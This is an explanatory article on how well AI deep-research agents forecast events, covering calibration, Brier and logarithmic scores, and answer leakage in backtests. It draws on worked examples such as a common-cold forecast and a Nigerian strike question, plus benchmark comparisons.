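# How Calibrated and Well-Sourced Are Forecasts by AI Deep-Research Agents?

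## What a deep-research agent does when asked for a forecast

A deep-research agent is an AI system that plans and runs many web searches, reads what it finds and writes an answer with citations. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025 and promised that it would do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Google sells similar agents. People also ask these systems for forecasts, such as whether a treaty will pass, when a technology will arrive, or how likely a disease is to disappear by a given year. The answer often includes a probability or a date, with links to web pages.

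Such a forecast can fail in several separate ways. The agent may be poorly calibrated, so that events it puts at 70% happen only half the time. A figure may be more precise than the evidence supports. A cited page may not support the claim next to it. Even a forecast with none of these faults may be less accurate than one from a skilled person or a betting market.

### A forecast about the common cold

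In July 2026, Scott Alexander described an example in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander asked an agent from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040 at 7%. The run cost $8, and the answer cited 212 sources.

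The agent gave four reasons for its forecast. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project's own roadmap put commercial products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and air cleaning is expensive to install and has a mixed record in trials. Finally, the US does not routinely track colds across its population, so a 50% fall might be impossible to demonstrate even if it happened.

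Alexander then asked a second AI system, from the startup Preseen, the same question, and it gave 8.8%. A superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording.

The agreement is some reassurance that 7% was not a fluke of one program, but it is much weaker evidence that 7% is right. Both AI systems search the same web, and systems of this type usually run on one of a few commercial models, so they could easily share an error. The outcome in 2040 will not show whether 7% was right either. If colds do halve, 7% may still have been a good estimate, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. Testing an agent's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and the existing records come mostly from questions that resolved within months.

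It is also unclear how much the digit means, since another run of the same agent might have produced 5% or 10%. If Alexander's three subagents worked like typical agents built at FutureSearch, the system saw most of its 212 sources only as search snippets. One run of such an agent looks at 50 to 300 snippets but reads only 5 to 20 pages in full, according to *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026).

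### From question to probability

Liptay and colleagues also published a full step-by-step record of one forecast. The question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university teachers, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions were simply to research the question, write a brief rationale and give a probability.

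The agent first restated the conditions: the strike had to begin inside the window, be called by the union's national leadership and last 168 hours without a break. It then ran three broad searches and two narrower ones, opened three news articles, and wrote short notes on each. In one note, it wrongly recorded that the union's current two-week warning strike already met the conditions, although that strike had begun on 13 October, two days too early. Two steps later it corrected the mistake and identified the sub-question that mattered, whether the union would call a new strike after the warning strike ended. It searched again and opened four more articles. After a total of ten searches and seven articles, it gave a probability of 72%.

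In its final rationale, the agent noted that the union had announced a sequence of escalating steps and that the union's president had said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". Against this, it noted that talks had made progress on five of seven demands. It then estimated "approximately 72%", with no formula connecting the evidence to the figure. A second run gave 75%.

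No qualifying strike took place. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December. One miss at 72% proves little, but the human forecasters who reviewed this case found that the agent had mistaken a bargaining position for a commitment. The agent had noted that the union would meet again after the two weeks, but it left this out of its final rationale. A stronger system from the same team had given a probability of 30%.

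Systems built for accuracy run this process several times and combine the results, because single runs are unstable. A single run may miss an important article or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate, meaning the frequency of similar events in the past. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research the question independently, and each drafts a probability. A supervisor agent then reads the drafts, runs further searches to settle disagreements between them and produces a single number. A statistical formula, Platt scaling, then adjusts that number to correct the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%. The supervisor's extra searches proved important, since a model that only read and merged the drafts was less accurate than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

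FutureSearch divides the work differently in its system for the betting exchange Kalshi. It assigns six research agents to each question to cover the current state of affairs, base rates, key factors, expert opinion, the case for yes and the case for no. Three model runs then each make a forecast, and the system reports the median, at a cost of about $0.60 per question. Combining forecasts is now normal practice. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, 86% of the winners in a fall 2025 tournament for forecasting bots did it.

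The startup Mantic describes another method, for questions about timing, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Deep-research agents first gather and summarise the evidence. A second model then describes several scenarios and gives each a weight and a probability distribution over when the event will happen. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.2 to a fast scenario, in which the event has a 50% chance of happening before the deadline, and 0.8 to a slow scenario with a 5% chance. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%. The same scenarios give a probability for any other deadline, so answers for 2030 and 2040 cannot contradict each other.

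Finally, the user receives a number and a written rationale with citations. FutureSearch's documentation page, *Forecast*, specifies a whole number between 3 and 97 for yes-or-no questions and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for questions about dates. After the research agents finish, a further pass adjusts each answer using what the system has learned from thousands of other forecasts. With this setting on, which is the default, the number depends partly on information outside the cited pages, so a reader cannot check its full basis from the citations.

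### Three kinds of system

People often use "AI forecaster" for three different things, and results for one do not automatically hold for the others.

Commercial deep-research products write reports. In OpenAI's product, the user can edit a research plan before the work starts and receives a structured document with citations, according to *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google's product works in much the same way. Its developer page, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, says a typical task takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3, while the larger version may run 160 searches and cost up to $7. The agent does not support structured output, so a developer cannot require it to fill in a field marked "probability". Google also advises users to tell the agent to label missing figures as projections or as unavailable "rather than estimating". This is sensible for a factual report but unsuited to forecasting,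 which requires estimates. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), which announced the current version, cites tests of retrieval and reasoning and an internal expert evaluation, none of which measures whether predictions come true.

A forecasting scaffold is software that uses one or more language models to search for information and make repeated forecasts, then combines the forecasts into a probability. FutureSearch, Preseen, Mantic and Cassi all build scaffolds. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes Cassi's. It breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final one. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast differs a lot from the market price, a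 model may revise the forecast. The company xAI used a very simple scaffold that gave its model a question and some search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them.

In the simplest arrangement, a language model receives the question and a prepared summary of the news, and cannot look anything up. Liptay and colleagues tested four models both this way and as agents that did their own searches. Claude Opus 4.6 made clearly worse forecasts from the summaries than from its own searches, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way.

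Most of the evidence about AI forecasting concerns scaffolds and plain models. *Dr-CiK* (2026) points out that tests of deep-research agents treat the retrieved information or the finished report as the final output, so they don't measure whether a prediction was accurate. A rare exception is *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which compared a new scaffold with two OpenAI deep-research models and an open-source research agent. On 142 questions that resolved in May 2026, the scaffold was the most accurate and used far fewer searches. The OpenAI models belong to the older o3 and o4-mini families, while the scaffold ran on GPT-5.4, so that comparison is not quite fair. But the open-source agent also ran on GPT-5.4 and still did worse. The result suggests that good research does not by itself make a good forecast, though it comes from the scaffold's own developers and covers a single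 month.

Liptay and colleagues' basic agents search archived web pages without any advice on forecasting. The team meant them to approximate what a paying user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gets, which makes them a useful substitute for direct tests of those products. But the agents had to give a probability for a precisely worded question, and a user who wants a report on the future of some technology may not ask a precise question.

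### What makes a question scorable

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning it receives a final answer under criteria fixed in advance. The criteria for the Nigerian strike run to several hundred words. They define the union's national leadership, exclude strikes at a single university, specify the time zone and require reports from at least two reputable Nigerian outlets. Such details can decide the outcome. The warning strike was nationwide and lasted more than seven days, but it did not count because it began two days too early. FutureSearch therefore advises customers to copy a betting market's rules word for word, including the clauses that look like boilerplate.

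The question about colds is much less precise. Alexander asked about the rate of colds, but the agent answered about US respiratory infections, which would normally include influenza and COVID-19. A halving could mean half as many colds or half as many people catching one in a given year. The pandemic distorted the years that would serve as a baseline, and no official count exists. The agent also calls halving colds in 14 years "without transformative AI acceleration" an extraordinarily high bar, so it is unclear whether the 7% includes futures in which AI greatly speeds up medicine.

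A scorable version might be whether a named household survey will report at least 50% fewer colds per person in 2039 than in 2027, with a rule for scoring the forecast if the survey ends before then. This version is testable but less relevant to the philanthropists, who want fewer people to get ill. A survey can change its method or lose its funding while the number of colds stays the same.

### Superforecasters, Pro forecasters and prediction markets

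A score means little without a comparison, because some questions are much easier than others. Being right 85% of the time shows no skill if the answers were all obvious. Researchers therefore compare AI systems, when possible, with skilled people and with markets on the same questions.

The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research project ran large forecasting tournaments and identified the best performers. In their summary of the findings, Alur and colleagues say that superforecasters are rare and consistently beat the combined forecast of a crowd, while experts often forecast poorly in their own subject. They also say that a superforecaster's skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another. A record of forecasting elections should therefore be applied with care to questions about technology. "Pro forecaster" is a narrower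 term for people whom Metaculus, a forecasting website without betting, selects for a strong record on the site and clear explanations of their reasoning.

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise trades at 7 cents, the price implies a 7% chance of the event. A trader who thinks the real chance is 12% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, so the price comes to reflect the opinions of everyone who trades. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* quotes Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describing the market Polymarket as a betting site for those who bet and a news site for those who only read the prices. How far to trust a price depends on how much money is behind it. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the lack of money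 on most questions the biggest barrier current markets face.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. On the Nigerian strike, which did not happen, the agent's 72% earns 0.72² = 0.518. The stronger system's 30% earns 0.30² = 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

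The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The 7% forecast about colds scores ln 0.93 = −0.07 if infections do not halve, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 93% probability, and ln 0.07 = −2.66 if they do.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect only by stating the probability they really hold. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the chance is b and states p, the expected score is

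b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when p = b. A forecaster who believes 7% and says 7% expects a score of 0.0651. Saying 0% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.0700, which is worse. For the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the expected value b ln p + (1 − b) ln(1 − p) is also best at p = b.

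Some reasonable-looking measures lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the probability and the outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believed 7% and reported a probability p would expect a penalty of 0.07 + 0.86p, which is smallest when p is 0. A contest scored this way would reward forecasters for reporting 0% for every event they thought unlikely.

The two proper scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score for one question cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Thinking Machines gives this as a possible reason why Mantic's model trained more stably on the Brier score. The difference matters for forecasts of unlikely events, including many about new technology. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 7% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.86 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores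 are −2.66 and −4.61.

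## Forecasting the future or finding the answer: leakage in backtests

A Brier score measures forecasting skill only if the forecaster did not already have the answer. In a live forecast, nobody has the answer yet, and researchers must wait for the question to resolve before they can score the agent's probability. In a backtest, researchers choose questions that have already resolved and ask the agent for a forecast as of some earlier date. They can score thousands of forecasts in a day, but they must hide from the agent everything that became known after that date. If later information reaches the agent anyway, researchers call it leakage.

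A language model without tools is fairly easy to backtest. If its training ended before the event, it cannot remember the outcome, and the researchers control everything else it sees. A deep-research agent also searches the web, which now contains the outcome, so a single search result can reveal the answer. An agent that searches well is more likely to find such a result, so a backtest may reward looking up the answer instead of predicting it.

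### How the outcome reaches the forecaster

The training data may run later than researchers assume. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model to warn users that its answers may be outdated, but they do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o whose official cutoff was October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model normally answered that it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a summit on 15 November. The press was already discussing a visit in October, so the model might have guessed. Still, the researchers advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

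Researchers often look for memorised answers by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older of these questions, because models know more about the period close to their training. Researchers can check more reliably by looking for a jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or by using a second model with a different cutoff as a control.

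Even partial leakage matters a lot. If a model would honestly forecast h, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome o, the Brier score becomes

(1 − w)² (h − o)²

When w is one half, the score is three quarters lower than the honest score. For example, a forecast of 30% for an event that happened scores 0.49, but if a vague memory moves the forecast to 65%, the score falls to 0.12.

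Agents can also find the outcome on the web. Most backtests have relied on search engines' date filters to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited two of these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. A language model graded the pages for leaks. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

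The filters fail when a page contains information newer than its stated date. A page about missile launches was first published in 2017, but its owners were still adding North Korean launches in 2023. A 2016 article on the same subject had a sidebar reporting a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war suggests that there had not been one by then.

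The team measured the effect by testing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Given only clean pages, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question. Given the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.108. The team chose badly affected questions, so leakage would improve the average score across a whole backtest by less. But a gap of 0.13 is far larger than the usual differences between leading agents.

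Removing the later pages doesn't eliminate leakage, because a search engine ranks old pages using present-day information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19.

The question itself may also contain a hint. In 2021 someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given that question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one test set that Paleka and colleagues examined had resolved early in this way. Questions written from news reports after the event, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, often contain stronger hints, because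 the news mostly covers things that happened.

### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

An audit from November 2026 shows how hard it is to separate memory from prediction, even when models cannot search. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models how likely phase 3 cancer trials were to finish. The main sample was 675 trials that started after 2015 and had results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of these, 75.4% finished. Each model received details of the trial's design, such as the disease, the treatments and the rules for admitting patients, but not its title or registry number, and answered with a whole number from 0 to 100. Stopping early does not necessarily mean that the drug failed, since many trials stop for lack of patients or money.

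One leak came from the registry's enrolment figure, which, once a trial has ended, gives the number of patients who actually enrolled rather than the planned number. The median was 296 in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. Fezzi found the leak by comparing successive versions of each registry record, and repeated the forecasts without the figure.

To test for memory, Fezzi showed the models the design again and asked them to identify the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, too many to be guesses. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was uninformative, because each answered yes for at least 89% of them. When Fezzi gave the models only the title and number and invited them to use their memory, they ranked the trials about as well as when given the full design without enrolment.

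Testing the models on recently published results would not have solved this, because results typically appear a year after a trial ends. Even the trials with the newest results had ended before Claude's training ended. Fezzi therefore collected 136 other trials whose final status appeared on or after 1 December 2025, the training cutoff of GPT-5.5. The table compares the two samples by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC columns leave out enrolment. The Brier scores and mean forecasts include it and cover only the 675 older trials.

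| Forecaster | Registry number recalled | AUC, older trials | AUC, later trials | Brier score | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.101 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.129 | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.130 | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.223 | 67.3% |
| Base rate from earlier trials | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 84.2% |

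Every model did worse on the later trials, either because memory no longer helped or because those trials were harder to predict. Fezzi tried to separate these explanations by comparing models with different training cutoffs. Claude's training ran to June 2026, so it could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, while GPT-5.5's could have included none. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been larger on those 93 trials, but it was 0.010 there and 0.237 on the other 43. Memory therefore does not seem to explain the lead, though the evidence is thin because only nine of the 43 trials stopped.

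Three of the models had better Brier scores than forecasting the base rate for every trial would have earned. DeepSeek did worse than the base rate because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Platt scaling improved its score to 0.148. All these scores overstate the models' forecasting ability, because the models had memorized many of the trials and had access to the enrolment figure.

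The models were also too pessimistic. Their mean forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, but 75.4% of the trials finished. Faulty memory may partly explain this. Of the trials that a model recalled as terminated, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had in fact finished.

Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials. A typical forecast varied by about two percentage points, but for about a fifth of the trials DeepSeek's answer jumped between 0 and 100%, so a single run of that model is a poor measure of its accuracy.

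### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers have tried to backtest models on events from before their cutoffs by telling them to ignore what they know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, some of which had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

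The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, closing 33%, perhaps because the training data cover famous events so heavily. On a question about whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the votes of the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

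Most leaks were harder to see. Under the instruction, about 98% of the models' written explanations did not mention later events, yet the forecasts were still too good. Models trained for extended reasoning mentioned later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap. A reader therefore cannot rule out leakage by checking the explanation.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both groups of questions, at 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the older questions were not simply easier. The researchers also compared two models on questions from late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally accurate on questions whose answers neither could have known.

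### Claims to match superforecasters

In May 2026 Metaculus argued that backtests had not shown that any AI system matched superforecasters. Claims of parity were based on questions that had already been resolved, and nobody had reliably reproduced the results in large live tests. In Metaculus's own live comparisons, its Pro forecasters had stayed ahead of the AI systems.

*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report by Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, made the most disputed claim. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, reported informally that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions. Critics also pointed out that the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts.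 Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's score. The system may also have had access to later information because of confusion over the model's cutoff and wrong dates on Google.

The claimed lead was tiny in any case. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a comparison of two AI systems on 1,810 questions has an uncertainty of about ±0.003. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a comparison on 177 questions would have an uncertainty of roughly ±0.01, more than five times the lead.

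Among claims that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters, Metaculus considered the one about Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster the most careful. The system scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters, though its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. The debate has since shifted to live tests. By summer 2026, FutureSearch had reported that its agent was ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

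### Live tournaments and frozen archives

Agents can't look up the outcomes in live tournaments, but these tournaments are slow and small. The best-known human tournament, the Good Judgment Project, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. A developer who changes an agent may wait months to learn whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the rival systems will have changed too, so nobody can rerun the old version under the same conditions.

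FutureSearch's alternative is Bench to the Future, which saves web pages before the outcomes are known. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced the first edition, and the question about the Nigerian strike comes from the second. For the second edition, the team wrote questions in October 2025 about events due by the end of December, saved an average of 10,100 web pages per question (about 16.2 million documents in all), and waited for the questions to resolve. After removing flawed questions, it had 1,417 left. Agents search with a tool called RetroSearch, which returns only saved pages from before the question's cutoff date. The server enforces the date, so agents cannot get around it. Writing the questions before the answers were known also avoids the problem of questions written from the news.

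The archive also has weaknesses. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that RetroSearch still uses live Google results to order the saved pages, so later events can push a page up the list. The questions also go out of date as new models appear. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ran to January 2026, seemed to know about events after October 2025. The third edition had 1,907 questions by summer 2026, and one full run cost about $2,000. FutureSearch says its rankings track those from live questions, but acknowledges that a team can overfit a test it uses repeatedly, so it treats outside tournaments as the final test.

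Wang and colleagues instead combine dated news captures and old Wikipedia revisions with live search, and use a language model to screen each web page for later information. They can build a test for a past date without having planned it in advance, but they rely on the screening to catch leaks. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that 1.37% of search results still leaked after date limits and a similar filter. Each forecast in their test could draw on up to 20 results, so if leaks fell at random, about 24% of forecasts with 20 results would include at least one, though not every leak would reveal the answer.

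Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoid later search rankings in *ForecastGym* by saving results from four search services every two days while a question is still open. When they repeated the same searches with date filters after the questions had settled, the results made the outcome nearly explicit for up to 92% of the questions. But the saved searches are fixed, so an agent cannot follow its own line of research.

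### How much weight to give each test

Live results deserve the most weight if they cover at least several hundred questions and someone other than the developer scores them. A backtest on pages saved before the outcome is good evidence about which of two agents is better, if both agents' models finished training before the questions opened. It is weaker evidence that an agent matches skilled human forecasters. A backtest that relies on a search engine's date filter deserves little weight unless the study measured the leaks, and one that relies on telling a model to forget later events deserves almost none.

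## Calibration: do events happen as often as the agents say?

An agent is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events it puts at 70% should happen. An overconfident agent gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. For example, only 75% of the events it puts at 90% might happen, and 20% of those it puts at 5%. An underconfident agent gives probabilities too close to 50%, so perhaps 85% of the events it puts at 70% happen.

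### Reading a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort an agent's forecasts into bins, usually ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). For each bin, they plot the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

An overconfident agent's curve is flatter than the diagonal. Its points lie above the line on the left, because events it thought unlikely happen more often than it predicted, and below the line on the right. An underconfident agent's curve is steeper than the diagonal. If the whole curve lies below the line, the agent expects too many events to happen. FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026) labels points above the line on its calibration chart underconfident and points below it overconfident, which matches the usage here only for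 forecasts above 50%.

A bin needs many questions before its observed frequency is a reliable measure of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 70% to 20 questions, the share of events that occur has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so anything from 50% to 90% would be unsurprising. With 100 questions, the range narrows to about 61–79%. Ten bins of 100 questions each require 1,000 resolved questions, more than most live tournaments provide.

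Many papers reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. It does not show whether the agent was overconfident or underconfident.

### Calibration is only part of accuracy

The Brier score combines calibration with a second skill, discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Some papers call it resolution or refinement. If an agent gives the probability pₖ to nₖ of its N questions, a share fₖ of those events happens, and a share f of all the events happens, then

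Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first sum is the miscalibration, and lower is better. The second is the discrimination, which lowers the score and so should be large. The last term depends only on the questions and is highest when half the events happen.

Suppose an agent assigns a 90% probability to 40 events, of which 32 happen, and a 10% probability to 60 events, of which 9 happen. The observed frequencies are 80% and 15%, so the agent is overconfident at both ends. Overall, 41 of the 100 events happen.

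- Miscalibration: 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.15)² = 0.0055
- Discrimination: 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.41)² + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.41)² = 0.1014
- Base-rate uncertainty: 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.2419
- Brier score: 0.0055 − 0.1014 + 0.2419 = 0.146

A second forecaster who says 41% on every question is perfectly calibrated, since 41% of the events happen. But these forecasts have no discrimination, so they are useless for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and they score 0.2419, much worse than the overconfident agent's. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that judging forecasters by calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

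FutureSearch published the same split for five agents on the 1,417 questions of the second Bench to the Future. The last column of the table is the Brier score minus the miscalibration, which is what each agent would have scored with perfect calibration.

| Agent | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own agent | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 0.117 |
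| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.142 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.162 |

The square root of the miscalibration is roughly the typical gap between an agent's forecasts and how often the events happened. This gap is about 4 or 5 percentage points for FutureSearch's agent, 7 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. With this many questions, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have a miscalibration of about 0.001 by chance (assuming ten bins), or a gap of about 3 points, so FutureSearch's agent has little miscalibration left to correct.

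Grok was better calibrated than Claude but much less accurate, because it was worse at discrimination, or telling likely events from unlikely ones. Perfectly calibrating all five agents would not change their ranking. The developer of the top-ranked agent ran the backtest behind these results, but the comparison between miscalibration and discrimination does not depend on which agent ranked first.

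### Models that cannot search

The worst figures on calibration come from models without access to current news. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know*, tested five models on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a benchmark built from Kalshi questions. All 300 closed in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. Each model received only the question, its description and an instruction to be calibrated. It answered yes or no, then gave a probability of yes from 0 to 100.

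Nel reported expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude did better than always forecasting the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.240. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the highest calibration error and reasoned at the greatest length.

Much of this result seems to come from a scoring error. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a number below 50 only once. It apparently stated its confidence in its own answer, but Nel scored that number as the probability of "yes". If the model answered "no" with 95% confidence and the event did not happen, it received a penalty of 0.9025 when it should have received 0.0025. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, while Claude's answers and numbers mostly agree.

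Nel also compared each model's average confidence in its chosen answer with the share of its answers that were correct, and the error does not affect that comparison.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap (points) | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
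| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. The evidence against extended reasoning is weak. The models also had little information about these events. Answering no to every question would have been right 60% of the time.

Claude's forecasts were too extreme at both ends of the probability scale. When its forecasts averaged 5%, 19% of the events happened, and when they averaged 95%, 70% did. The higher group had only 20 forecasts, so the true frequency there could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

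KalshiBench provides little evidence about deep-research agents, whose main advantage is that they can look things up. It is a better guide to how well calibrated an agent is when its searches find nothing useful and it relies on the model's memory. Only one of the 300 questions was about science and technology.

### Overconfidence is not universal

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found overconfidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developers trained to forecast using questions with known outcomes. The model received news articles with each question and could not search for more. It wrote its own short answer, such as the name of an organisation, and gave a probability that the answer was right. Its probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but much too high above that. Answers it put at 75% were right 44% of the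 time, and answers it put at 93% were right 70% of the time.

The model also did not lower its confidence when its answers varied more between runs. As the researchers raised the randomness of its output, the share of repeated runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Its average confidence stayed near 50%, and its accuracy stayed near 37% except at the most extreme settings, where it fell.

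Other systems err in the opposite direction. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster needed a correction because its models' forecasts were too close to 50%. In one of Metaculus's early tournaments, the Pro forecasters often went below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to the middle. The bots may not have been underconfident, though, because a forecaster who knows less should stay closer to the base rate.

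The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Nel's models and the Eternis model chose an answer and then judged how likely it was to be right. Both people and models may be overconfident in an answer they have just chosen. The AIA Forecaster instead gave a probability for an event specified by someone else. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by asking the same model the same questions in both forms.

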